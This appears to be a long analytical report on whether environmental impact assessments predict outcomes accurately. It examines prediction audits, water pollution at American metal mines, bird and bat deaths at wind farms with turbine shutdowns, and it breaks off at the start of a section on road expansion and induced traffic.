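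At one dam, for example, the assessors expected lampreys, which swim upstream from the sea to spawn, to get past the new wall by crossing the land beside it. The plan was to keep suitable vegetation there to help them. The lampreys couldn't get past, so the managers filled cracks and smoothed sharp corners on the wall, and laid mesh to guide the animals across. Later monitoring showed that this worked. An auditor of predictions would record an error, and an auditor of compliance would check only whether the managers had looked after the vegetation. Neither would record that the lampreys were reaching their spawning grounds.

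Of the 340 predictions in the six assessments, 150 had no corresponding impact. In about a third of these cases, managers had taken steps that prevented the impact, so the prediction was not a false alarm. One mineral processing plant had released foul-smelling gas because its pollution controls worked less well than expected. Before doubling the plant's capacity, the company went through a second assessment, upgraded the old equipment and installed better equipment in the new section, and serious odor problems did not return. Prediction audits are supposed to help people use one plan's failures to improve the next in this way.

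*Towards increasing the utility of follow up in Canadian EA* also calls for follow-up that is broader and more practical than checking predictions and mitigation. Such follow-up is more useful to the people running a project, but it can't replace checking accuracy, because officials have only the forecast when they decide whether to approve the project. The managers could repair the lampreys' route because the problem was visible and the wall was easy to alter. If the dam had flooded the only habitat of a rare plant, good management afterward would not have helped. The six projects were also a small set of preliminary cases, with no comparison group of projects that went ahead without an assessment.

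### One outcome, several scores

In an invented example, a quarry's assessors predict that pumping will lower the water in a village well by 2 meters, and the company promises to deepen the well if this happens. The water falls by 5 meters, and the company deepens the well.

Four auditors with the same facts could score this prediction differently. One who scores direction marks it correct because the water fell. One who uses Buckley's apparent method gives it 40 percent, or 2 divided by 5. One who accepts errors of up to half the predicted amount marks it wrong, because the largest acceptable fall would be 3 meters. One who scores compliance gives the company full marks. None of the four scores measures whether the deeper well still gives enough water, which the villagers might care about most.

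The main audits differ in the same way:

| Audit | What the auditors counted | Out of what | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (Culhane) | Close, or complicated but arguably accurate | 239 effects | 29% |
| Australia (Buckley) | Closeness of the number to the outcome | Numerical, testable predictions | Average of 44% |
| Britain (Wood and colleagues) | Accurate or nearly accurate | 488 auditable predictions | 79% |
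| Western Australia (Morrison-Saunders) | Accurately predicted | 75 impacts that occurred | 57% |
| Western Australia (Morrison-Saunders) | Carried out as planned | 284 management measures | 92% |
| Finland | Right direction | Effects with both a prediction and follow-up | Usually right |

The American and British figures differ partly because the two teams treated vague predictions differently. Culhane's team kept them in the total, and removing them raises the American result to 45 percent. The rest of the gap could reflect stricter judges, harder predictions or worse forecasting. The two teams would have had to score some of the same cases to separate these explanations.

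### Whether predictions have become more accurate

The older audits cover different countries and kinds of project, and no two used the same scoring rule, so their figures of 44 percent in 1991 and 79 percent in 2000 don't show a trend.

Newer research doesn't settle the matter either. *Years late and millions short* (Collard, Dempsey and colleagues, 2023) compared the predicted economic benefits of coal mines in British Columbia with the results. As its title indicates, the benefits came late and fell short, which fits the American finding that agencies overstated economic effects more often than they understated them. The study matters because officials often approve projects on the grounds that the economic benefits outweigh the environmental harm, but rarely check whether the benefits arrived. However, it covers only one industry in one province and does not test predictions about water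 or wildlife.

Several studies from low- and middle-income countries examine the quality of assessments without measuring their accuracy. *An evaluation of air quality impact prediction performance* used a checklist to grade reports on large Indian projects in four sectors. The reports were strongest at identifying sources and types of pollution, and the study recommends training consultants better so that their predictions are more precise. A high grade means that the assessors followed good practice, but it can't show whether the air later contained as much dust as they predicted. *The Performance of Environmental and Health Impact Assessment Implementation*, a study of eastern Thailand, notes that most researchers use this kind of checklist to judge the quality of impact statements.

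Checklists are popular partly because reviewers need only the assessment document to complete them, while an audit of outcomes needs years of measurements. *The Environmental Impact Assessment of Sanitation Projects in Chile* analyzed a sample of 76 from the 5,336 sanitation projects that developers submitted for assessment between 1994 and 2019. It found weaknesses in the system and proposed improvements to follow-up after approval. *Biodiversity Monitoring in Impact Assessment Follow-up*, about a large mine in the Brazilian Amazon, warns that regulators may not have the resources to do follow-up well. Richer countries have the problem too. Ann Joyner, a Canadian consultant and lecturer, told *Canadian Consulting Engineer* in 2000 that her profession used formulas to decide how far waste sites should be from houses, but seldom went back to find out whether the residents were affected as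 predicted. Most projects had no budget for it.

The people who write the forecasts have little reason to check them. In the survey edited by Porter and Fittipaldi, Buckley observed that a developer wants a statement that wins approval quickly and cheaply, so a consultant with a record of accurate predictions would not necessarily get more work. Few statements identify who made each prediction, so such a record is hard to build. Buckley suggested that independent agencies carry out routine audits.

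Accuracy is therefore still largely unmeasured. EIANZ, the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, describes only a handful of attempts to verify predictions, with mixed results. In its view, assessors rarely miss an impact entirely but often overestimate or underestimate one. That is a reasonable reading of the British audit, though Buckley's mining projects are an exception.

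Even regular audits could mislead people who looked only at the success rate. Suppose British assessors wrote more precisely and regulators collected more data, so that 200 of the 377 untestable predictions became testable, and half of those proved accurate. The success rate would fall from 79 to 70 percent (483 accurate predictions out of 688), even though no forecast had become worse and officials knew more than before.

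## Water pollution at American metal mines

Environmental forecasts are easier to check at metal mines than at most other projects. State regulators hold years of water samples from many mines, and an auditor can compare these with legal limits on substances such as arsenic even when the impact statement contains no numbers. In *Comparison of Predicted and Actual Water Quality at Hardrock Mines*, mining engineer James Kuipers, geochemist Ann Maest and colleagues (2006) used such records to check the forecasts for 25 mines. As far as they knew, nobody had systematically compared predicted and actual water quality at mines before.

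The team began with 183 major American mines that had operated since 1975, most of them open-pit gold and silver mines in the West. NEPA or a similar state law applied to 137, usually because the mine was on federal land. No single archive held all the assessments, so the team spent about 16 months collecting 104 documents, which covered 71 mines. It then chose 25 mines that varied in climate, metal and mining method and had water records that were fairly easy to obtain.

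### How assessors forecast a mine's water quality

A metal mine can pollute water in several ways. Many gold mines use cyanide to dissolve gold out of crushed rock, and the solution can leak. Blasting leaves nitrate behind. Acid drainage can last much longer than either. It usually begins with pyrite, a mineral made of iron and sulfur. Little oxygen reaches pyrite deep underground, but once miners dig it up and break it, air and water turn the sulfur into sulfuric acid:

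4 FeS₂ + 15 O₂ + 14 H₂O → 4 Fe(OH)₃ + 8 H₂SO₄

The acid dissolves copper, zinc, cadmium and other metals, and water carries them into streams and wells. Limestone and similar minerals neutralize acid, so rock that contains enough of them may never cause trouble. If these minerals run out before the pyrite does, the water can turn acid decades after mining began.

Assessors start by describing the site, including where the waste will go and how water could carry pollution away from it. They then test rock samples. The most common test for acid, called acid-base accounting, compares the acid a sample could produce with the acid it could neutralize. At the Thompson Creek molybdenum mine in Idaho, samples of tailings (the ground-up rock left after processing) contained 0.8 percent sulfur. Neutralizing the acid from 1,000 tons of these tailings would take about 24 tons of limestone. The minerals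 already in the tailings could neutralize only as much acid as 6 tons of limestone would, so acid was likely. The assessors ran this test only after acid had appeared in 1988. In the original impact statement of 1980, they had assumed that the tailings would behave like low-grade ore.

Acid-base accounting doesn't show when rock will produce acid. To estimate that, assessors can repeatedly expose rock to air and water for weeks or months and watch for acid. They can also soak a sample briefly and measure which metals dissolve.

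The next task is to estimate how much rain will seep through the waste, where groundwater will carry it, and how much a stream will dilute it. A computer model can combine these estimates with the rock tests. Assessors adjust the model until it reproduces past measurements from the site, then use it to forecast conditions that don't exist yet. *Predicted Versus Actual Water Quality at Hardrock Mine Sites* (Maest, Kuipers and colleagues, 2006), a conference paper on an earlier version of the research, reports on the modeling for 24 mines. Assessors had modeled water quality at 11, only water quantity at four, and neither at nine.

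An impact statement could contain two forecasts of water quality, which Kuipers and colleagues call "potential" (without mitigation) and "predicted" (assuming mitigation works). For example, assessors might rate a waste pile as a moderate threat to a nearby stream, add a plastic liner to the plan, and predict that the stream would meet legal standards. No one ran field or laboratory studies at any of the 25 mines to find out how much the mitigation would improve the water. Assessors seem to have based the second forecast on professional judgment or unstated assumptions.

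### What happened to the water

By 2006, mining had raised pollutants in surface water or groundwater above legal standards at 19 of the 25 mines (76 percent). Toxic metals such as copper, lead and mercury exceeded the standards at 12 of the 19, arsenic and sulfate at 11 each, and cyanide at 10.

| Water affected | Mines where mining pushed it above a standard | Assessors had rated the threat low before mitigation | Assessors had predicted a low impact after mitigation |
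|---|---|---|---|
| Surface water | 15 of 25 | 3 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Groundwater | 13 of 25 | 2 of 13 | 10 of 13 |

The figure of three comes from the study's mine-by-mine list, but one of its summary tables gives four. In this table, a low impact after mitigation means the water would stay within the standards, so those forecasts were clearly wrong. Kuipers and colleagues conclude that the forecasts before mitigation were more accurate. That is probably right, but the comparison makes the earlier forecasts look slightly better than they were, because most were ratings of "moderate" potential, which almost any outcome would fit.

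Nearly all the documents predicted acceptable water quality after mitigation, so an official could not use those forecasts to tell a safe mine from a dangerous one. The forecasts were right at three mines in the California desert with no permanent streams on site, but the same prediction made for every mine would also have been right there.

The law helps to explain this uniformity. NEPA does not forbid harmful projects, but other laws set water standards, and an agency generally could not approve a mine that it expected to break them. It seems likely that assessors added mitigation to a plan until the forecast met the standards. Rejecting mines with bad forecasts could also have made the remaining forecasts look too optimistic, but this probably explains little here, because the team found hardly any bad forecasts even though its 71 mines included several whose owners had withdrawn their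 proposals.

The consultants who predicted water quality also had a financial reason to be optimistic. *Predicting Water Quality Problems at Hardrock Mines* (Septoff, 2006), a summary for the public, points out that mining companies choose and pay these consultants and can comment on their predictions before regulators see them. It adds that companies often do not rehire consultants who predict poor water quality, but gives no figures.

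Nine of the 25 mines in the study had developed acid drainage, and at eight of those nine (89 percent) the assessors had initially rated the risk low or given no information about it. Because that percentage covers only mines that developed acid drainage, a regulator reading a new impact statement cannot use it to judge how often a low rating is wrong. Assessors gave a low rating in at least one document for 18 of the 25 mines, and six of those 18 had acid drainage by 2006. An error rate of one in three is still poor, and it will rise if more of the 18 develop it later.

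### Golden Sunlight, from forecast to outcome

The Golden Sunlight gold mine in Montana opened in 1983. For its 1981 impact statement, assessors tested a single mixed sample of ore and found that it could produce acid. A later review could not establish exactly where the sample came from. The assessors set the result aside, partly because older mine workings and waste piles on the site had not produced acid drainage. The laboratory had also ground the sample much finer than the rock at the mine, and advised that coarser rock generally exposes less of the sulfur-bearing minerals, "although this may not always be the case". The assessors called the risk of acid drainage minimal and planned no mitigation for the waste rock.

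The assessors took the tailings more seriously, because these would contain cyanide solution that could reach groundwater. The company would put the tailings on a clay liner behind a dam, dig a trench to cut off seepage, and pump any escaping liquid back. With these measures, the assessors expected the facility to discharge nothing in practice.

By 1990, cyanide and copper had reached wells downhill from the tailings. Copper rose as high as 65 milligrams per liter, about 50 times the level at which federal rules require water suppliers to act. The clay liner had failed because of errors in design and construction, and the synthetic liner under a newer tailings area failed too. The company built underground walls and drilled wells to intercept the polluted water. Some polluted water still escaped because more leaked than the company expected and it did not always keep the pumps running. The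 company also bought out nearby landowners and arranged replacement water.

The acid forecast also failed. When assessors tested the waste rock again in 1990 for an expansion, every sample produced acid in the laboratory. The company promised to indefinitely treat any polluted water that left the site, and the agencies issued a finding of no significant impact. Citizens sued, which led to a full impact statement in 1998. By then some of the waste piles were already producing acid. The new model predicted that seepage would reach the groundwater within 30 to 100 years and that acidity and metals would rise steeply after about 3,000 years. In the worst case, the most serious effects would arrive in about 600 years. No one will be able to check most of this forecast in time to help the people who rely on it.

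Some springs near the mine are acidic, but nobody can tell how much of the acidity the mine caused. Iron deposits around the springs suggest that the mountain was producing acid long before mining began, and no one recorded the springs' chemistry before then.

More testing might not have prevented the first mistake at Golden Sunlight, because the assessors already had a correct result and explained it away. With the tailings, they identified the threat correctly but overestimated how well the remedy would work.

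### Promises that companies kept but that did not work

Kuipers and colleagues sorted the causes of failure into mistakes about the site and mitigation that failed. Assessors had misjudged the chemistry of the rock at 11 mines, and at six of those they had also misjudged the flow of water. Mitigation failed at 16 mines. Because the two groups overlap, their list of mines gives this division:

| What went wrong | Mines |
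|---|---|
| Both the description of the site and the mitigation | 9 |
| Only the mitigation | 7 |
| Only the description of the site | 2 |

The description of the site was wrong at the Zortman and Landusky mine in Montana. The first assessors tested no rock and assumed that the company would dig up only ore that had already weathered and could no longer produce acid. The company then used acid-producing rock to build parts of the mine in stream valleys. Engineers had also designed the site for a storm expected only once in 100 years, but at least four larger storms hit in about 25 years. If the engineers' estimate had been right and storms in different years were independent, the chance of this would have been less than one in 5,000, which is low enough to discredit the estimate.

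The most common mitigation failures were leaking liners, broken embankments and tailings spills, which occurred at nine mines. At four mines, companies tried and failed to prevent acid by separating the rock that produces it or mixing that rock with rock that neutralizes acid. At another, Beal Mountain in Montana, the company treated its leftover cyanide solution and sprayed it on land. The treatment removed too little of the cyanide, and what remained killed plants and reached the groundwater.

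Only three of the 16 mines fell into the study's category of missing or inadequate mitigation. At the other 13, the company had apparently put the measure in place. Promises of mitigation scored highest in Culhane's audit, and managers in Western Australia carried out 92 percent of their planned measures, but these results don't necessarily show that the measures worked. An inspector at Golden Sunlight could have confirmed that the company had laid a clay liner even as cyanide was leaking through it.

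Failed measures at mines are also hard to repair. Unlike the dam wall that blocked the lampreys in Australia, a liner lies under a huge mass of waste, so a company usually has to leave the leak and catch the polluted water farther on. At the Grouse Creek gold mine in Idaho, the 1992 impact statement mentioned capturing and treating groundwater as a backup, but the company did not install the equipment then. Cyanide appeared in groundwater and a stream in 1995. After the company added the backup, monitors detected no further effect on surface water from 2001 onward. According to the study, extra measures of this kind worked in every case, but its own account of Golden Sunlight contradicts this.

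Kuipers and colleagues recommend that impact statements include the chance that each measure will fail, and that companies plan a second measure from the start. The forecast also affects who pays for cleanup, because regulators require companies to set aside money in case they go bankrupt and base the amount largely on predicted water quality. The owner of the Beal Mountain mine had set aside $6.3 million when it went bankrupt in 1998. By 2006 the state and the US Forest Service had spent more than $6 million beyond that.

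### A simple rule about the site

Detailed models can still be inaccurate. At the Flambeau mine in Wisconsin, assessors used one to predict the chemistry of water in the pit after the company refilled it with waste rock. They predicted 1,360 milligrams of sulfate per liter, and the highest later reading was 1,700. The highest readings for iron and manganese were 12 and 37 milligrams per liter, compared with predictions of 0.32 and 0.725. By the scoring method that Buckley appears to have used in Australia, the model would score 80 percent for sulfate, 3 percent for iron and 2 percent for manganese. Comparing predictions with the highest readings makes the model look less accurate, but it does not explain errors this large.

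The study examined a much simpler guide. Under this guide, a mine is risky for surface water if it has a permanent stream on site or discharges into one, and if its rock has a moderate or high potential to produce acid or release contaminants. Thirteen of the 25 mines met both conditions, and 11 of those exceeded a surface water standard. Assessors had predicted that 10 of the 11 would not. Of the 12 mines that did not meet both conditions, nine had usable records, and four of those nine exceeded a standard. This is a clearer comparison than the study's own, which uses the rate for all 25 mines. The pattern for groundwater was similar.

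This result overstates how well the first assessments identified risky mines. For each mine, the team used the highest rating of the rock in any document, including those written after pollution had appeared. At six or more of the 13 risky mines, the assessors who wrote the first document had either judged the potential for acid and contaminants to be low or not tested for it. A regulator relying on those first documents would probably have put these mines in the safer group. If six of them are moved to that group, 5 of the 7 remaining risky mines exceeded a standard, compared with 10 of the 15 others, so the gap almost disappears.

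The rule may still be a sensible way to decide which mines need the closest review, as Kuipers and colleagues propose. It takes little work to apply, and the distance to a stream is hard to get wrong. But it also depends on an accurate rating of the rock, and assessors had misjudged the rock at 11 of the 25 mines. Nor can engineers use the rule to determine which contaminant to treat or how much water to expect. Someone would have to test it on a new set of mines, using only what assessors knew before digging began.

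### How far to trust the numbers

Earthworks, a group that campaigns for stricter control of mining, published the study with support from the Wilburforce Foundation. Federal regulators and industry consultants reviewed drafts, though the team had difficulty getting every example and the whole text reviewed. The study lists the forecast and outcome for each mine, so readers can check its totals more easily than its judgments about why forecasts failed.

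Earthworks' summary overstates two of the study's findings. According to Septoff, 73 percent of mines exceeded surface water standards despite predictions that mitigation would prevent it. The study found this at 11 mines, which is 73 percent of the 15 that exceeded the standards but 44 percent of all 25. Septoff also reports that every mine was predicted to comply, while the study found this prediction in nearly all the documents. One exception was the McLaughlin gold mine in California, where assessors correctly predicted pollution even with mitigation.

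The choice of mines matters more than the funding, because mines with known problems tend to have more water records, and a sample chosen partly for its records will probably contain too many of them. The team tried to correct this by including mines without notable problems. The conference paper by Maest and colleagues covered 22 of the final 25 mines, plus two still under construction. The team later added the three California desert mines, none of which exceeded a standard. Without them, 19 of 22 mines, or 86 percent, would have exceeded a standard, instead of 76 percent. With so few mines, Septoff's estimate that roughly 75 percent of all major American mines would exceed the standards is only a rough guess.

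A count of mines that exceeded a standard also groups very different harms together. The Lone Tree mine in Nevada mostly complied with its discharge permit but received fines for some breaches, and it counts the same as Zortman and Landusky, where acid polluted several streams. McLaughlin had won environmental awards, and the industry presented it as a model. Regulators recorded no surface water violations there because of how they calculated the baseline, and they had exempted its groundwater from enforcement. The study counts McLaughlin among the mines that polluted both surface water and groundwater because it compared the samples directly with the standards.

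## Bird and bat deaths at wind farms

Birds and bats that hit a wind turbine usually fall close enough for searchers to find them and count the deaths at each turbine. Before a wind farm is built, assessors count the living animals at the site and infer how many will die. Researchers in Spain and Britain later compared these predictions with the carcasses found under the turbines.

### Fifty-three proposed sites near Tarifa

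Tarifa, in southern Spain, lies beside the Strait of Gibraltar, where huge numbers of migrating birds cross between Europe and Africa. Developers proposed wind farms at 53 sites there and later built 20 of them. Ferrer, de Lucas and colleagues compared the assessments of the proposed sites with the deaths at the 20 wind farms (*Weak relationship between risk assessment studies and recorded mortality in wind farms*, 2012). They found no earlier study that had made this comparison, although several countries used such assessments to decide where wind farms could go.

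In 1999 and 2000, observers with binoculars watched the sites from fixed points over a full year. They spent 7,267 hours and counted 291,278 birds, more than a third of them griffon vultures. For each sighting they noted the species and whether the birds flew below, at or above the height of the future blades. The assessors then calculated a collision index for each site:

Collision index = birds per hour + percentage of birds at blade height per hour + e^C + e^E

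Here C is the percentage of species known to be prone to collisions, and E is the percentage of endangered species. A second index rose with the number of nests nearby and fell with their distance from the site. The assessors rescaled both indexes to run from 0 to 1. Planning authorities used them, along with their own judgment, to sort the sites into three levels of risk.

The collision index adds different kinds of quantities and gives them equal weight. Its first term counts all birds regardless of height, and only the second reflects how many fly at blade height. According to Ferrer and colleagues, such assessments assume that deaths rise in proportion to the number of birds.

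Officials approved 20 sites, most of them at the lowest level of risk, and refused 33. The approved sites averaged 31 birds per hour, compared with 46 at the refused ones.

The 20 wind farms, with 252 turbines, began operating between 2005 and 2008. Thirteen trained observers searched the ground around every turbine every day. They found 596 dead birds, including 138 griffon vultures. The death rate of 1.33 birds per turbine per year was among the highest reported.

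| Birds counted per hour before construction | Share of the variation in deaths that the count explained | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| All birds | 0.04% | Essentially flat |
| Birds of prey | 4% | More birds, slightly fewer deaths |
| Griffon vultures | 14% | More birds, more deaths |
| Kestrels | 14% | More birds, more deaths |

None of the four relationships was statistically significant, nor were those between the two indexes and the deaths. Twenty wind farms are a small sample, so chance could have hidden a modest relationship. But even a true correlation of 0.4, about the highest that fits the result for all birds, would explain only 16 percent of the variation in deaths.

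### Why the bird counts were a poor substitute for deaths

The number of deaths depends on how many birds pass and on how likely each one is to hit a blade. Suppose 50 birds an hour pass one wind farm and 1 in 100,000 hits a blade. At another, 20 birds an hour pass and 1 in 20,000 hits a blade. The second wind farm will kill twice as many birds, although an assessor who only counted passing birds would call it safer.

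The risk of a collision depends on the species and the exact position of the turbine. Vultures and other soaring birds follow wind currents shaped by hills and ridges, so a turbine on one of their routes can be dangerous even if few birds cross the site. The assessors could not watch the air around each future turbine because the plans did not yet show where the turbines would stand.

To find out which scale mattered, Ferrer and colleagues calculated how much deaths varied between wind farms and between turbines within the same wind farm. They expressed the standard deviation as a percentage of the average:

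| | Between wind farms | Between turbines in the same wind farm |
|---|---|---|
| All birds | 114% | 179% |
| Birds of prey | 102% | 213% |
| Griffon vultures | 52% | 151% |

They concluded that assessors should study individual turbine positions and individual species. The table supports this, but less strongly than it appears to, because small counts vary a lot by chance. If 138 vulture deaths were spread at random across 252 turbines, the variation between turbines would be about 135 percent, close to the figure in the table. For all birds, chance alone would produce only about 65 percent, so the differences between turbines are much too large to be due to chance.

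The assessors had used the number of passing birds, which is easy to measure, as a substitute for the number of deaths. More hours of watching would have made the count more precise but no better at predicting deaths. Even a measure that seems closer to the harm can predict it less well. For vultures and kestrels, the number flying at blade height was a worse predictor of deaths than the total number, perhaps because observers had trouble judging height. Only a comparison with actual deaths can show whether a substitute works, and officials had been approving and refusing wind farms for years without making one.

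Other problems may have weakened the forecasts. The observers did too much of their watching in east and west winds, and wind direction affects where soaring birds fly. At least five years also passed between the counts and the first deaths, long enough for bird numbers to change.

### The sites that nobody built on

One objection is that officials had already refused the most dangerous sites. If officials approve only projects with low predicted risk, a useful forecast can look useless because the remaining projects are too similar for their differences to show up in the results.

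The effect could be large at Tarifa. The standard deviation of the bird counts was 8.7 birds per hour at the approved sites and 27.7 at the refused ones. Suppose developers had built on all 53 sites and the counts had explained 25 percent of the variation in deaths across them. If the same relationship held at every site, the counts would explain only about 4 percent of the variation among the 20 approved sites, and a study of 20 wind farms would usually fail to detect the relationship.

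Ferrer and colleagues gave two replies. The first was that the approved and refused sites overlapped a great deal in their counts of vultures and kestrels. They used the results from the 20 wind farms to forecast deaths at the refused sites. The forecast was 0 to 3.4 vulture deaths per turbine per year for the refused site with the most vultures, and 0 to 1.5 for the one with the fewest. Ranges this wide and overlapping would not help an official much.

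This reply is only partly convincing. It uses a relationship estimated from the approved sites, so it has the same problem it is meant to answer. Vulture counts also varied only about half as much at the approved sites as at the refused ones.

Their second reply was that the approved wind farms had some of the highest death rates on record, so the assessments had failed to limit approval to low-impact projects. This point is stronger because it does not depend on a correlation. The refused sites might have been even worse, though. The study shows that the counts did not predict which approved sites would have more deaths, but the counts may still have helped officials avoid a few terrible sites.

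### Bats at British wind farms

British assessors had a similar problem with bats, which they usually survey by recording calls from the ground. Lintott, Richardson and colleagues (2016), in *Ecological impact assessments fail to reduce risk of bat casualties*, used data from 46 wind farms they had searched for dead bats between July and October. They could obtain the wildlife assessments for 29 of these.

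In 18 of the 29 assessments, the assessors either decided that they did not need to survey bats or concluded that the project would not significantly affect any protected species. Bats died at half of these 18 sites, at rates of 1 to 64 a month. The assessments had some predictive value, since sites with a higher perceived risk tended to have more deaths. The rank correlation was 0.36, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched perfectly.

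An error rate of one half probably overstates how often the assessors were wrong. A prediction of no significant effect allows for some bat deaths, and one a month might not affect the local population. Sixty-four a month is much harder to reconcile with that prediction. The study also covered only wind farms that developers built, the same limitation as in the Tarifa study.

The assessors had recognized a significant risk at the other sites, but bats still died there despite the mitigation. One of these sites had the highest death rate in the study. Lintott and colleagues concluded that the mitigation had been ineffective, but their data don't establish this because they could not observe how many bats would have died without it.

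Turbines may also attract bats, for example by drawing insects or emitting ultrasound. If so, even a perfect survey before construction would underestimate the risk, because the project would change where the bats go. Fiona Mathews, who led the research, told Mongabay that most of the harm could be dealt with once the turbines were running (*Bat threats difficult to anticipate on wind farms*, 2016).

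### Newer models and the birds that steer away

Assessors now often use a collision model, which goes further than the Tarifa index by forecasting a number of deaths. Cook, Salkanovic and colleagues, in *A critical appraisal of 40 years of avian collision risk modelling*, found 52 such models. Many have roughly this structure:

Deaths = birds entering the area swept by the blades × chance that a blade hits a bird passing through × (1 − avoidance rate) × share of time the turbine is running

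The avoidance rate is the share of expected collisions that birds prevent by steering away. Assessors usually take it from official guidance instead of measuring it at the site, and a common default is 98 percent. Raising the rate from 98 to 99 percent halves the forecast number of collisions, because the share of expected collisions that still happen falls from 2 to 1 percent.

The assessment for an 11-turbine offshore wind farm near Aberdeen, Scotland, predicted 94 collisions a year assuming a 98 percent avoidance rate and 24 assuming 99.5 percent, or between 2.2 and 8.5 per turbine. A camera later monitored one turbine in daylight for 19 months and recorded no collisions, according to *Review of Aberdeen Bay Collision Monitoring Data* (Cook, 2025), a report for the company that made the camera system.

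The higher forecast was almost certainly wrong for that turbine. It implied about 13 collisions in 19 months, and a camera that detects only half of collisions would have had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of recording none. The lower forecast implied three or four. The same camera would have had almost a 1 in 5 chance of missing them all, so the result does not rule out the lower forecast. *High-resolution multi-sensor technology reveals low collision risk to seabirds* (Skov, Tjørnløv and colleagues, 2025) also found a low risk at this wind farm, using radar and cameras over two breeding seasons.

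At two Japanese wind farms, by contrast, the models predicted too few deaths. Shimada and Matsuda, in *Validation of Japanese Collision Risk Models Using Post-Construction Carcass Survey Data*, compared two models' forecasts with the carcasses that searchers found. After allowing for gaps in the searches, they estimated about 5.4 times as many carcasses as predicted, with a plausible range of 3 to 10. They assumed that the searchers found every carcass remaining in the area they searched, so the true gap may be larger. Shimada had helped develop one of the models, which makes it less likely that the study was biased against them. But two wind farms are too few to show how the models perform across Japan.

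A German study using radar and cameras found avoidance rates above 99.8 percent and no link between the number of migrating birds and the number of collisions, according to Skyborn's *New study shows bird–turbine collision risks far lower than assumed*. Skyborn develops wind farms and helped pay for the study. A model predicts a tenth as many deaths with 99.8 percent avoidance as with 98 percent. The findings from Scotland, Germany and Japan suggest that no single default avoidance rate works everywhere.

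The best evidence that prediction has improved comes from Spain. In *Fine-scale collision risk mapping and validation with long-term mortality data*, Morant, Arrondo and colleagues (2023) fitted 177 griffon vultures with GPS trackers. They used the tracks to estimate how often vultures crossed each 5-kilometer square of mainland Spain and how likely they were to fly at blade height there. They multiplied the two estimates to map collision risk, then checked the map against recorded deaths.

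The map explained 50 percent of the variation in vulture death rates between 31 provinces and 28 percent between 543 wind farms. The 28 percent is twice what vulture counts explained at Tarifa (14 percent), though the two samples are very different. The map still missed some wind farms where many vultures died. It could help a government choose a region for new turbines, but a developer would need finer detail to decide which ridge to avoid. It also covers only one species, a bird large enough to carry a tracker.

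### Stopping the turbines when birds approach

At Tarifa, the authorities stopped relying on the original forecasts to protect vultures. Since 2008 they have required the wind farms to stop turbines when large birds are in danger. Observers watch from dawn to dusk every day. When a vulture heads toward the blades, an observer telephones the control room, which stops the turbine within three minutes. The observer still has to make a prediction, but only about one bird over the next few minutes rather than thousands of birds over the next 20 years.

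Ferrer, Alloing and colleagues (2022), in *Significant decline of Griffon Vulture collision mortality in wind farms*, studied the results at 20 wind farms with 269 turbines:

| Average deaths per year | 2006–2007, before the stops | 2008–2020, with the stops |
|---|---|---|
| Griffon vultures | 116.5 | 36.2 |
| Small perching birds | 66.0 | 103.7 |
| Bats | 23.5 | 27.2 |

The average number of vulture deaths fell by 69 percent. The study's headline figure of 92.8 percent comes from a trend line drawn through all 15 years. In 2020, the last year, 18 vultures died, 85 percent fewer than the average before the stops.

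The study had no comparison wind farms and only two years of data from before the stops. The authorities acted because deaths were high, so some decline might have followed anyway. But vulture deaths stayed low for 13 years while the number of vultures counted over the strait each autumn rose from 606 to 4,418. Deaths of small birds and bats, which observers can't spot in time, did not fall significantly, so it is unlikely that the searchers had just become worse at finding carcasses. The stops probably prevented most of the vulture deaths that would otherwise have occurred.

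The stops also reduced the wind farms' energy production by only about 0.5 percent. They lasted 108 minutes on average, and in 2020 there were 8,927 stops for vultures. Many of the birds would probably have missed the blades, but stopping one turbine unnecessarily for an average of less than two hours is a much smaller loss than abandoning a whole project, which can happen when an impact assessment wrongly predicts harm.

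Cameras can do some of the observers' work, but the evidence for them is weaker. McClure and colleagues (2021), in *Eagle fatalities are reduced by automated curtailment of wind turbines*, studied a Wyoming wind farm where cameras detected eagles and triggered turbine stops. Eagle deaths fell by 63 percent there and rose by 113 percent at a nearby wind farm without the system. The apparent 82 percent reduction relative to the nearby farm therefore comes partly from the rise in deaths there.

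Huso and Dalthorp (2023), in *Reanalysis indicates little evidence of reduction in eagle mortality rate*, argued that statistical errors had greatly exaggerated both the size of the effect and its precision, and called for several more years of data from several sites. McClure and colleagues (2022) used better data for a new analysis, *Confirmation that eagle fatalities can be reduced by automated curtailment*, and estimated that the system prevented 4.91 eagle deaths a year relative to the comparison site. The plausible range ran from 11.27 fewer deaths to 0.27 more. The cameras probably helped, but data from one pair of wind farms are too limited to show by how much.

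Operators can protect bats without detecting individual animals by keeping the turbines still until the wind reaches a higher speed than usual, typically above 5.5 meters per second. They lose little energy because turbines produce little in such light winds. If operators apply this rule everywhere, it also protects bats at sites where the assessors expected none.

Detection during operation works because a turbine can stop in minutes and restart the same day, whereas a mining company can't easily remove a leaking liner from under its waste. But it has not replaced prediction before approval. The British guidance in NatureScot's *Bats and onshore wind turbines* (2021) still begins with a survey and an assessment. Offshore, where carcasses fall into the sea, assessors still rely heavily on collision models, according to *Avian Collision Risk with Reference Wind Turbines*. Officials must also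 choose the site in advance, and a wind farm on a poor site may need thousands of stops a year for as long as it operates.

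## Road expansion and the traffic it creates

A project can change the behavior that assessors are trying to predict. Some wind turbines may do this by attracting bats, but the problem is better documented for roads. When a wider road makes trips faster, people drive more, and transport researchers call this extra driving induced travel. An assessor who treats the amount of traffic as fixed will misjudge the road's effect on congestion, air pollution and greenhouse gas emissions.

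### How a new lane fills up

Widening a congested road first raises speeds. Some drivers then switch from other roads or from quieter times of day, which fills the new lane but adds little to total driving. Other people give up the train for the car, make trips they would have skipped, or drive to more distant shops. Over several years, households and businesses settle farther out because the longer trip has become bearable. Bus services that lose passengers may get worse, which gives people another reason to drive.

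Researchers measure the effect with an elasticity, the percentage change in vehicle-miles traveled (VMT) that results from a 1 percent increase in lane-miles. A lane-mile is one lane, one mile long. Suppose a county has 1,000 lane-miles of freeway, on which people drive 5 billion miles a year, and the state adds 100 lane-miles, or 10 percent:

| Elasticity | Extra driving per year | Traffic per lane, compared with before |
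|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 200 million miles | 5.5% lower |
| 0.75 | 375 million miles | 2.3% lower |
| 1.0 | 500 million miles | The same |

*Traffic Forecasts Ignoring Induced Demand* (Næss, Nicolaisen and Strand, 2012) reports that international studies put the short-term elasticity of traffic with respect to road capacity at about 0.3 to 0.5. The National Center for Sustainable Transportation's *Background on Induced Travel* gives 0.7 to 1.0 for major roads after 3 to 10 years. A new lane therefore usually relieves congestion at first, but most or all of the relief later disappears. These figures are averages, and a new lane on an empty road would induce much less traffic.

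### What impact statements left out

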